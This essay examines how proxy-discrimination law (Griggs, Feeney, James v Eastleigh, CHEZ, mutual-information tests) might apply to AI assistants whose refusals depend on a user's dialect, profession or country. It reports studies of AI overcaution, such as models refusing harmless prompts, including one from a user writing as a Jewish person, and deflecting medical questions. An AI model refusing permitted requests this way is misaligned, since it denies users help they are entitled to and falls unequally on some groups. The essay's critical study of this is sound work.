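# Proxy discrimination law and AI refusals that depend on who is asking

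## Discrimination law's basic terms and what a refusal policy is

Proxy discrimination disadvantages people through a seemingly neutral trait, such as a postcode or a way of speaking, that correlates with race, sex, age or another legally protected trait. Courts and legislatures developed the law on it mainly for employers, lenders and insurers. AI assistants raise a related problem because they learn in training to refuse some requests, and those refusals can depend on who seems to be asking. Little legal writing applies discrimination doctrine directly to refusals, so much of the analysis relies on analogy.

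Suppose two women ask the same assistant how much of a sleeping pill they can safely take in one night. The only difference is that the first writes in standard English and the second in African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The second woman types "how much of this safe to take?", leaving out "is", as that grammar allows. The assistant gives the first woman the usual adult dose, the maximum and a warning about alcohol, but gives the second an apology and the number of a crisis line.

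The pair is invented but plausible. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the safety filters around image generators, found one text filter that over-flagged harmless prompts in African American English and another that missed harmful content in the same dialect. Chatbots may behave differently. In an experiment reported in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), only one model refused anything, and it refused far more often when a user said he was Black than when the instruction was in African American English.

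### The legal terms

A protected characteristic is a trait on which a law forbids discrimination. For example, a restaurant may not turn away a diner for being Muslim, though it may turn her away for having no booking. The list varies by statute. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, color, sex, national origin and religion. Neither list includes dialect, so the refused user has to connect her dialect to her race.

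Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a landlord commits disparate treatment by telling Black callers that a flat is taken and then showing it to white callers. The rough British equivalent is direct discrimination.

Disparate impact requires no such motive. It arises when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification. The standard example is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971, reproduced by FindLaw). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma for all but its lowest-paid department. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirement continued to do the work well without a diploma, and the company had never seriously studied whether the diploma predicted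 performance. The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intentions do not make them lawful. The EEOC (2000), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, later wrote in a letter that an employer can be liable for a neutral practice without meaning to discriminate.

Britain's version, indirect discrimination, has four parts: (1) someone applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everybody; (2) it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage; (3) it puts the complainant at that disadvantage; and (4) the person applying it cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

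US federal agencies have recently pulled back from enforcing disparate impact rules. SHRM, a human-resources association, reported that the EEOC was ending its investigations of disparate impact claims. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) describe similar moves by the Education Department and the Federal Trade Commission. SHRM notes that Title VII still prohibits disparate impact discrimination.

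A proxy is a neutral trait that carries information about a protected characteristic. The year a job applicant left school reveals her age almost exactly. Dialect is a looser proxy for race, since many Black Americans do not speak African American English and some other people do. Since January 2024, Britain's Equality Act has also protected a person who lacks the characteristic but suffers substantively the same disadvantage as those who have it, so a white speaker of the dialect might in principle bring a claim too. Courts and scholars disagree about how close the link between proxy and characteristic must be.

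Which label fits the sedative case depends on why the system refused, which nobody can see from the chat. If the system in effect infers from the dialect that the user is Black, and refuses for that reason, the refusal resembles disparate treatment. If it treats unfamiliar grammar as a sign of distress, whoever is writing, the refusal looks more like disparate impact. The difference matters to a defendant because a legitimate aim can justify indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, and preventing overdoses is an obvious candidate. The Act's definition of direct discrimination allows that defense only for age.

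### What counts as a refusal

AI assistants can decline to answer in many ways. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each reply by the content it provided, because models sometimes state a refusal and then answer anyway, or appear to comply without answering.

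An outright refusal gives the sedative user nothing she asked for. A partial refusal might give her the usual dose but not the maximum. A change of subject might offer her tips on sleeping better. Redirection was common among the replies that Li and colleagues coded as non-compliant, of which 55% proposed another topic or task and 39% supplied a substitute. Nine in ten of these replies still contained an explicit refusal. All of the prompts were harmful, though, and mistaken refusals of harmless questions may well look different.

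*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) uses "partial refusal" broadly, for a reply that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer, an ethical remark or some element of refusal. Under that definition, the full answer with its alcohol warning might count as a partial refusal. The paper's automatic classifier scored 98.4% on refusals but only 55.9% on partial refusals, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

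Counting only outright refusals can miss nearly all failures to do a task. Haq and Saldías found 1,743 replies that failed to do the assigned task, of which 38 were explicit policy blocks. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt". Some of those may have been confusion, since the task was to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia sentence. The result is the same for the user, but the difference would matter to a court or a developer looking for the cause.

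A false refusal is a refusal of a request that was in fact harmless. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure it as a conditional probability:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt})$$

Across 21 models with downloadable weights, the false refusal rate ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% on a benchmark of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. This rate barely correlated with how often the same models complied with harmful prompts (r = −0.03). A high false refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a model is better at refusing harmful prompts.

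The refusal in the sedative case may not be a false refusal. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 consumer questions about two common painkillers to eight models, which wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the dosing rules prohibit. A confident answer can therefore be more dangerous than a refusal, and the woman who got one was not necessarily better off. The model with the fewest wrong approvals recognized only 21.6% of the permitted doses. Forty-two of the questions lacked a decisive fact or called for clinical judgment. An assistant that asks which pill, what strength and what else the user has taken is responding properly, and it would be odd to call that a refusal. The problem in the sedative case is that the assistant answered the other woman even though the same facts were missing.

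A false refusal leaves the user without the information, so she may guess, ask a worse source or give up. She may also feel misread. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including mental health professionals and users who sought mental health support from chatbots. One man had told an assistant that a single drink now tired him more than a couple had when he was young. The assistant replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt infantilized and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. Other users described shame, or the loss of something like a friend.

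Another user, however, later decided that the assistant had been right to send him to professional help, and added that he lived ten minutes from a hospital. A referral is worth much less to someone who lives farther away. The professionals in the survey also rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than the users did. These samples are small and self-selected, so they can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

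### A policy with no written rule

Duke Power's diploma requirement was a rule anyone could read, so a worker could tell whether he met it and a court could compare it with the census figures. An assistant's refusal policy, meaning the pattern by which it declines some requests and answers others, is mostly unwritten.

Part of the pattern can be built in through a separate filter, which may block a message whatever the model would have said. This seems to have happened to about 2% of the prompts that Li and colleagues sent. The rest comes from post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts a language model's numerical weights, often billions of them, until it tends to give the kinds of reply the developer prefers. The weights contain no written rule about sedatives or grammar. The trained part can matter more than the filter. When Khorramrouz and Levy switched Google's adjustable filter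 for Gemini 1.5 Pro from off to its "block only high" setting, the mix of refusals and answers did not change significantly.

Developers write policies, and some train their models on them, but Tang and colleagues observe that even these methods leave the model to judge whether and how to comply with a given request. A developer can therefore publish a policy that treats dialect as irrelevant and still train a model whose refusals depend on it. Outsiders cannot easily find out why, because developers disclose little about the training data and design of their safeguards, a complaint Khorramrouz and Levy make about both open and proprietary models.

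A user who is told that her question "could be unsafe" still cannot tell whether the system would have answered the same question in standard English. In Li and colleagues' sample, 70% of refusals cited harm, illegality or ethics, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the system's own rules. The stated reasons are themselves a product of training.

"Policy" is still a fair word because the pattern is fairly regular. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits varied less within a family of models than between families, even across generations and sizes, and they suspect that post-training objectives are responsible. With so few generations to compare, the result for over-refusal fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The regularity appears only over many responses. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) stress in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, that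 chatbots can answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next. One answer and one refusal could therefore differ by chance, so showing a policy requires sending the two versions many times.

### How a user's traits reach the system

A refusal can depend on who is asking only if the system receives some sign of who that is, which can happen in four ways.

- The user states it. She may mention that she is a nurse, or 70, or Black. Haq and Saldías imitated this with a one-line biography giving the user's race, sex and job.
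- The user's words imply it. Dialect does this, and so can a choice of topic, or a name at the top of a CV that she pastes in for editing.
- The product remembers it. ChatGPT's memory feature saves details for later conversations unless the user turns it off, and in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues report, the commonest single entry was the user's name. The system had access to a name in roughly 15% of a user's chats. A separate feature lets users write a standing profile of themselves.
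- The account supplies it. A company may know a customer's region from billing details or a network address, and may estimate her age from how she uses the service. It can pass such facts to the model, or use them to apply stricter settings.

Users have much more control over some of these cues than others. A stated cue is one the user declares, and she can leave it out next time. An implied cue is one the model can infer, and a user who writes in African American English can withhold that cue only by changing how she writes. Memory carries cues into unrelated conversations. A name saved while the assistant was formatting a job application may still be there months later, when the user asks about sleeping pills. Account data is in place before she types anything, and she may never learn that the company has estimated her age.

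Whether a model's replies depend on how it receives information about a user's identity is an open question. Eloundou and colleagues supplied names through memory and through the written profile, and found almost identical patterns of harmful gender stereotypes in the replies (r = 0.97). In Haq and Saldías's experiment, however, stating an identity and writing in a way associated with it had very different effects on refusals.

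### The person who asks and the people asked about

Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the user in the conversation. They contrast it with fairness to third parties, such as loan applicants ranked by a system. People described in a request are also third parties. In the sedative case, proxy discrimination in refusals is a matter of first-person fairness because the user who asked the question is the one who loses out.

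Much of the research on biased refusals looks at the group a request targets rather than the person making it. Khorramrouz and Levy adapted prompts from an existing dataset into 800 templates that ask for hateful or demeaning text about a group, filled in 41 different groups, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They never varied the user's identity. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish, Muslim or transgender, and less often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. The only difference that wasn't significant was GPT-4o's difference by gender. Khorramrouz and Levy call this uneven refusal across target groups selective refusal bias.

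Here a refusal protects the group in question, so the lower refusal rate for the French means they get less protection than Mexicans do. For the woman with the sleeping pills, the refusal is the injury. Readers of a table of refusal rates by group need to know which kind of refusal it reports, or they will conclude that the wrong group is worse off.

The categories can overlap. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a harmless prompt whose writer calls Judaism "my heritage and my identity" and expresses pride in being Jewish. Llama 3 8B refused to respond, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A safeguard presumably meant to protect Jewish people from abuse blocked a reply to someone writing as a Jewish person, who therefore has a complaint as a user.

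## When a neutral trait counts as a proxy

The woman in the sedative case has to connect her dialect to her race. But almost any trait correlates a little with some protected characteristic, so courts need a rule for deciding which correlations matter. The law professor Hellman (2025) argues in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that calling a trait a proxy for race means saying that decisions based on it deserve the same scrutiny as decisions based on race.

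Judges and scholars have proposed at least four tests. A trait may count as a proxy because of why someone chose it, because of where its usefulness comes from, because it coincides with the group, or because the resulting decisions reveal who belongs to the group. The tests often give different results in the same case.

### Intent: someone chose the trait because it tracks the group

Under the US Constitution, a neutral trait is a proxy only if the decision-maker chose it for its effect on the group. The leading case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when, Hellman notes, 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. Legislators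 did not discriminate if they foresaw that women would lose out and accepted this in order to reward veterans.

The Court reasoned similarly about a private employer in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993). The company fired a man whose pension was about to vest, and he sued under the federal age discrimination statute. Long service correlates with age, but the Court treated the two as distinct, so firing someone over his pension is not in itself firing him for his age. Pension status can be a proxy for age if an employer targets people with a certain status on the assumption that they are likely to be older, but a strong correlation alone is not enough. Prince and Schwarcz use the case in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) to show how closely the law once tied proxies to intent.

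Intent is hard to prove, and some appeals courts have accepted a very close fit between trait and group instead. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), the Seventh Circuit gave the example that a rule against gray-haired people is in effect a rule against older people. The Ninth Circuit repeated the example in a footnote to *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach*, a case about a California city's zoning rules for group homes for people recovering from addiction. There the court defined proxy discrimination as the use of criteria that are "almost exclusively indicators of membership in the disfavored group" and classed it as facial discrimination, as if the rule had named the group outright.

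When a neutral trait matches a protected group less closely, a plaintiff has to prove motive from the circumstances. The Ninth Circuit listed statistics that nothing else explains, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and the legislative record. It also rejected the trial judge's view that the group homes had to find a similar business that the city had treated better. A city is still discriminating if it harms some people outside the group it is targeting in order to reach that group. Five judges dissented from the court's 2014 order declining to rehear *Pac. Shores*. They called liability for a bad motive behind a neutral law "an entirely unprecedented theory", an objection that bears more on proof of motive than on close proxies such as gray hair.

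The direction of the fit matters. Nearly everyone with gray hair is older, so a rule against gray hair burdens almost nobody else. The veterans' preference looks like an equally close fit at 97.7%, but it disadvantaged non-veterans, who included many men. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, calls such one-way relationships asymmetric substitutes. An accent may be a very good sign that someone was born abroad, even though many people born abroad do not have one. African American English is asymmetric in the same way.

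Fagan would also treat a close fit between a neutral trait and a protected one as evidence of intent. Suppose a university routinely rejects applicants with accents, and accent matches national origin 95% of the time. He argues that the university probably knows about such a conspicuous link, and that the inference is stronger if someone points out the link and the university carries on. *Feeney* is an obstacle to this argument because knowing about an effect is different from wanting it. Fagan's better argument is that if other variables would serve the university's goal equally well, and accent only screens for national origin, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for keeping it.

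None of this works well for software. Hellman points out that the intent test would find almost no proxies in machine learning, since people rarely instruct a system to use a neutral trait against a group. Prince and Schwarcz also assume that an AI system cannot discriminate intentionally unless a person builds in the discriminatory aim, or at least knows that the system is discriminating and keeps using it. That exception could matter to a company that audits its AI assistant and finds a dialect gap. Under *Feeney*, the company could reply that it released the model in spite of the gap rather than because of it.

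The intent test also covers well-meant choices. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, worries that governments will use proxies to get around bans on affirmative action. Its paper *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny* defines proxy discrimination as using a non-racial characteristic "to achieve a racial result". That would cover a college that favors first-generation students in order to admit more Black applicants. The US Attorney General's July 2025 guidance, which Hellman quotes, takes the same view of institutions that receive federal money. The US rule on credit discrimination now prohibits proxies only when they are intentional.

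### Usefulness: the trait works because of its link to the group

Prince and Schwarcz drop the requirement of intent. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the discriminator "at least in part" because it does so. They class unintentional proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact, so the defendant may still be able to justify the practice.

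Their main example is a life insurer that sets prices with AI. The system charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership presumably predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family connection to those cancers. It is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added genetic predisposition to the model.

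Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers end up paying more. If variables such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy, adding race to the model would leave membership as predictive as before. The same variable can therefore be a proxy for one characteristic and only a source of disparate impact for another.

Fagan gives a numerical example in which a bank predicts loan defaults perfectly from whether each applicant has changed her surname and how many joint bank accounts she has. Each fact explains half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the share explained by those two facts falls to zero. They had predicted default only because they indicated who was divorced, and US lenders may not refuse loans because of marital status.

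Prince and Schwarcz then ask why the protected characteristic predicts the outcome, because the answer determines whether better data would fix the problem. They distinguish three cases.

- In causal proxy discrimination, the characteristic itself produces the outcome. Anyone with enough repeats in the Huntington's disease gene will almost certainly develop the disease. An insurer's system that cannot use genetic tests may rely instead on visits to a support group's website, and no amount of other neutral data will make the gene irrelevant.
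- In opaque proxy discrimination, the characteristic stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Insurers have had little direct data on how carefully people drive, though devices that record sudden stops are changing that.
- In indirect proxy discrimination, the characteristic stands in for something measurable that the system happens to lack. Suppose a job suits tall people and the applications do not give height. A system might infer sex from Netflix viewing and use it as a rough guide to height. If the employer records height, the system no longer needs the proxy.

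Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is virtually inevitable in the causal and opaque cases when the law bars use of the characteristic itself. Removing the obvious proxies only makes the model rely more on less obvious ones. Real cases mix all three kinds. For example, women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because of measurable habits such as smoking, and perhaps partly because of social roles that are hard to quantify. Prince and Schwarcz accept that this mixing makes identifying proxy discrimination in practice "immensely difficult".

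Hellman objects that the usefulness test misses redlining, the refusal to lend in mostly Black neighborhoods, when an algorithm does it and no one intended it. Zip codes reflect wealth and income as well as race, so they would still predict repayment in a model that included race. This objection works if a proxy's predictive value has to come *only* from its link to race, which is how Hellman reads the test. But Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires only that the value come "at least in part" from that link, and a zip code could meet that. This looser wording could cover almost any variable, though, because almost all of them will lose a little predictive power when race is added to the model, and the definition sets no minimum.

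Fagan proposes a measure called proxy power, which combines how strongly a variable correlates with the protected characteristic and how much it contributes to predicting the outcome. An analyst can add it up across a whole model. If two credit models are equally accurate, but one has a proxy power for race of 0.08 and the other 0.05, Fagan would have the law favor the second. The law could set a minimum for proxy power, but Fagan prefers a maximum, and he suggests that lawmakers could set caps over time as they learn more about it.

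The measurement is less reliable than its precision implies. Fagan's simplest method adds race to a model and checks how much more of the outcome the model explains. If the share rises from 65% to 70%, race accounts for 5%. But in his own example of the bank, the surname and the joint accounts already explain every default, so adding marital status doesn't raise the share. The method would therefore give the purest possible proxies a score of zero. Fagan does warn that it is accurate only in some settings.

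The usefulness requirement also excludes some refusals. Prince and Schwarcz say that if a protected characteristic has no link to the outcome, there can be disparate impact but no proxy discrimination. So if an accident of training makes an assistant refuse people who write in a dialect, and the refusals make nobody safer, the dialect is not a proxy under their definition. That sounds backwards, since pointless refusals are the hardest to defend. The user would have to bring an ordinary disparate impact claim instead, and the developer would have little justification to offer.

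### Inseparability: the criterion coincides with the group

British and EU law can treat the use of a neutral-looking criterion as direct discrimination even when nobody meant any harm. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), Mr. James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a council pool. She got in free and he paid 75p, because the council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help people living on reduced incomes. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly, because Mr. James would have got in free if he had been a woman. The pension age itself depended on sex, so the criterion could not be separated from sex.

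This principle is narrow because the match between the neutral trait and the protected one has to be exact. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court found no direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation when a Belfast bakery refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". People of every orientation support gay marriage, and the bakers objected to the message, whoever ordered it. This is probably the closest of these cases to a chatbot's refusal. An assistant is in the bakers' position only if it declines a topic no matter who raises it.

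The EU's Court of Justice was more flexible in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). To prevent tampering, it said, an electricity company had put its meters six or seven meters up in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though other people lived there too. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. The Court left the Bulgarian judges to decide whether the company had such a reason, but it pointed to reports that the company blamed the tampering mainly on Roma.

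*CHEZ* therefore does not require an exact match. It is closer to the intent test, except that the company need not have wanted to disadvantage Roma. A stereotype about who steals electricity could be enough, even if the company cared only about theft. Under *Feeney*, a US court would probably ask whether the company chose the district because Roma lived there.

Courts have a reason to define direct discrimination narrowly. British law allows no justification for it in race cases, so a finding that a criterion is inseparable from race usually decides the case.

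### Information: the decisions reveal the group

In 2026 Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposed a test that ignores reasons and individual traits altogether. It looks only at how much a system's decisions reveal about the people it sorts. The measure is mutual information, a concept from information theory, which captures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For group membership $X$ and decision $Y$, it is

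$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of people who are in group $x$ and get decision $y$, $p(x)$ is the share in group $x$, and $p(y)$ is the share who get decision $y$. The result is measured in bits. With two groups of equal size and two possible decisions, 0 bits means that knowing the decision doesn't help you guess a person's group, and 1 bit means that you can always determine the group from the decision.

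Swisher's example is a hiring model that sorts 1,000 applicants, half of them white and half Black. It recommends 400 of the 500 white applicants and 100 of the 500 Black applicants. White applicants with a recommendation are 40% of the total, white applicants without one 10%, Black applicants with one 10%, and Black applicants without one 40%. Each group and each decision makes up half of the total, so if race and decision were unrelated, every combination would have a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calculation is then

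$$I = 2\left(0.40\log_2\frac{0.40}{0.25}\right)+2\left(0.10\log_2\frac{0.10}{0.25}\right)\approx 0.542-0.264=0.278\text{ bits}$$

Swisher suggests a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits, or 10% of the maximum, which this model well exceeds. Above that ceiling, the law would presume proxy discrimination, even if no single input looked like a stand-in for race.

The trouble is that mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, as Swisher himself notes. One direction is easy to see. If every $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, each fraction in the formula is 1 and each logarithm is 0. For the other direction, use the fact that $\ln t \le t-1$ for any positive $t$, with equality only when $t=1$. Setting $t = p(x)p(y)/p(x,y)$ and summing over the combinations that occur gives

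$$-I\ln 2=\sum p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x)p(y)}{p(x,y)}\;\le\;\sum p(x)p(y)-\sum p(x,y)\;\le\;0$$

The last step holds because the first sum is at most 1 and the second is exactly 1. So $I$ is never negative, and it is zero only if $p(x,y)=p(x)p(y)$ for every $x$ and $y$. For a hiring model, $I$ is zero when the model recommends white and Black applicants at the same rate, which is statistical parity, and positive when the rates differ.

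The test measures disparity, so it cannot distinguish a proxy from a real difference between the cases. Suppose the job legally requires a license, which 400 of the white applicants and 100 of the Black applicants hold, and the model recommends exactly those people. The result is 0.278 bits. If the job requires no license and the model guesses race from applicants' names, but recommends the same number from each group, the result is still 0.278 bits. It would also be the same if the model favored Black applicants by the same margin.

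Swisher still favors the test, for several reasons. Plaintiffs in disparate impact cases generally have to identify the practice that hurts them, which is nearly impossible when a disparity comes from a hundred interacting inputs. Mutual information avoids this problem because it applies to the system as a whole. Courts also wouldn't have to decide whether a zip code is "really" a proxy for race or a sensible guide to commuting time. Companies can usually calculate mutual information from data they already hold. Any ceiling would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the existing four-fifths rule, under which US agencies treat a selection rate below 80% of the best-treated group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

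He also favors mutual information because it detects any kind of dependence, while a correlation coefficient can miss some. That is true in general but makes no difference in his example, because with two groups and two decisions, zero correlation already means independence. The choice of measure could matter for an assistant that gives full answers, partial answers and refusals.

The best defense of the proposal is that it only creates a presumption. The company could still try to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists, and the license requirement would come up at that stage. Swisher says that mutual information is not a universal measure of fairness, but he does claim that it measures whether a neutral classification substitutes for group membership. The license example shows that it does not, so mutual information works better as a trigger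 for an investigation than as a definition of a proxy.

Even as a trigger, a ceiling of 0.1 bits of mutual information would miss most unequal refusals, because refusals are usually rare. Suppose two equally large groups use an assistant, which refuses 2% of one group's requests and 10% of the other's. The second group's refusal rate is five times the first's, but the mutual information between group and refusal is only about 0.022 bits. The second group's rate would have to be about 26% to reach the ceiling.

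### Dialect, profession and country

The tests give very different results when applied by analogy to three invented refusals. The first is the sedative case. In the second, an assistant tells users who say they are doctors the maximum dose of a drug, but refuses to tell users who say they are nurses. In the third, it declines chemistry questions from accounts registered in one country.

| Refusal depends on | Intent | Usefulness | Inseparability | Information |
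|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Not a proxy unless someone chose it to affect Black users; some appeals courts might accept the close fit | Proxy only if dialect helps by signaling race | Not under *James*; possible under *CHEZ* | Below the ceiling: about 0.004 bits |
| Claimed profession | Not a proxy for sex unless someone chose it to affect women | Probably not a proxy | Not a proxy | Above the ceiling: about 0.147 bits |
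| Country | Depends on why the developer restricted it | Depends on why country predicts harm | Not under *James*; possible under *CHEZ* | Up to 100% of the maximum, but possibly under 0.1 bits |

Dialect fails the intent test because, as far as anyone can tell, nobody chose it as a basis for refusal. The user's best argument in the United States is the gray-hair argument. The direction of the fit helps her, since the refusals harm people who write in the dialect, and most of them are Black. It is unclear, though, how many exceptions "almost exclusively" allows.

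Under the usefulness test, the dialect is a proxy if it improves the system's predictions of harm only by revealing race, but not if it does so because unfamiliar grammar resembles the writing of people in distress, whatever their race. In Britain, the dialect fails to match race exactly, as *James* requires, because some white people speak it. A lawyer could still argue from *CHEZ* that the refusal happened for reasons relating to ethnic origin, but that case concerned a company that had reasons, and it is uncertain how a court would find reasons in a set of numerical weights.

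The information score is low because the harm falls on only part of the group. Suppose half of the users are Black and a third of those write in African American English. If the assistant refuses 10% of requests in the dialect and 2% of all others, the refusal rate for Black users as a whole is about 4.7%. That yields roughly 0.004 bits, a twenty-fifth of Swisher's ceiling. The assistant would pass the test even if every refusal in the dialect were unjustified.

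The pattern is reversed for profession. About nine in ten nurses are women, so refusing nurses falls mostly on women. But the job plausibly matters in itself, because doctors generally have wider authority to prescribe. Knowing a user's sex as well would add little. A developer who drew the line for that reason would resemble the Massachusetts legislature in *Feeney*. The assistant also refuses male nurses, so the criterion and the group do not coincide. Profession counts as a proxy only under the information test. If equal numbers of doctors and nurses ask, half of the doctors are women, and the assistant refuses every nurse and no doctor, then knowing whether a user was refused gives, on average, about 0.147 bits of information about the user's sex.

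Country is harder because it can mean several things. An account's billing country is where someone lives or pays, which is different from national origin, although in many countries the two nearly coincide. A user who says she is Iranian has stated her nationality, which Britain's Equality Act includes in its definition of race, so no argument about proxies is needed. A developer that blocks a country because of sanctions is acting despite the effect on that country's nationals. A developer that blocks it because it believes people from there are likely to build weapons is much closer to the electricity company in *CHEZ*, and under the usefulness test the country would then be a proxy for national origin.

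The information score for country depends heavily on whether it is expressed in bits or as a percentage of the maximum. Suppose 1% of users come from the country, everyone there shares a national origin that no other user has, and the assistant refuses all of them and nobody else. The decision then reveals perfectly whether a user has that national origin. Yet the mutual information is only 0.081 bits, because there was so little uncertainty about each user's origin beforehand. A total ban would fall below a ceiling of 0.1 bits. It would exceed Swisher's alternative ceiling of 10% of the maximum, because it would score 100%, but that ceiling does not help with the dialect case.

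Dialect is more likely to count as a proxy under two other accounts than under the tests in the table. One is the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's view, as Hellman describes it, that a trait is a proxy when it picks people out through a causal chain that began with discrimination against their group. African American English is a strong candidate because it developed under slavery and segregation. This account doesn't require proof of what the developer wanted or how well the dialect predicts anything.

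Hellman thinks a trait counts as a proxy if the protected characteristic helps cause the outcome through it, and if treating people differently because of the trait has a social meaning similar to treating them differently because of the protected characteristic. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, carries much the same meaning as rejecting women. Hellman thinks zip code is a less clear proxy for race, and that being a first-generation college student does not qualify. By this test, a refusal that depends on African American English looks more like the Wellesley case, because many readers recognize the dialect as Black speech and some look down on it for that reason. The nurse could fairly say that the assistant underrated her training, but she would have a harder time arguing that it demeaned her as a woman.

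## How disparate impact claims work in credit, insurance and hiring

A disparate impact claim avoids much of the argument about what counts as a proxy. The plaintiff has to show that a practice harms her group more than others, but she doesn't have to prove that a zip code or a dialect stands in for race. The parties then argue over whether the defendant had a good enough reason for the practice. The US Supreme Court set out the stages of such a claim in employment cases and later accepted similar claims in housing. Regulators applied the idea to credit, though the federal government has now abandoned it there.

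### The stages of a claim

The plaintiff first names a practice. In *Griggs* this was easy, because Duke Power required a diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests. The Court noted that in another case, 58% of white candidates but only 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included those two.

In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that plaintiffs had to identify the specific practices responsible for a disparity. Alaskan salmon canneries filled their unskilled jobs mostly with Filipino and Alaska Native workers, and their better-paid jobs mostly with white workers. The plaintiffs blamed several practices at once, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria.

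Congress softened that rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employee must still identify the practice that caused the disparity, unless she can show that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then treat the whole process as one practice. At least in employment cases, this partly answers Swisher's complaint that nobody can tell which of a model's hundred inputs caused the disparity.

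The next step is to show a disparity, which depends on the groups being compared. The cannery workers had compared the racial makeup of the unskilled workforce with that of the skilled one. The Court wanted a comparison between the people in the skilled jobs and the qualified people available to fill them, since a cannery is not to blame for a local shortage of qualified nonwhite candidates for jobs such as accounting.

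The plaintiff also has to show that the practice caused the disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas nonprofit complained that state officials awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, again by five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it called for "robust causality" so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they had not created. In 2016 the trial judge dismissed the nonprofit's claim because it had not pointed to a specific policy that caused the pattern.

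Claimants do not always have to explain why a test disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), British civil servants had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that it was enough for the claimants to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage by failing.

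The defendant then has to justify the practice. *Griggs* required a "manifest relationship" to the job. *Wards Cove* required only that the practice serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way, and it left the plaintiff to disprove the employer's justification. The 1991 Act put the burden of proof back on the employer, which must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not make the same change to the age discrimination statute, so employers can defend themselves more easily against claims by older workers.

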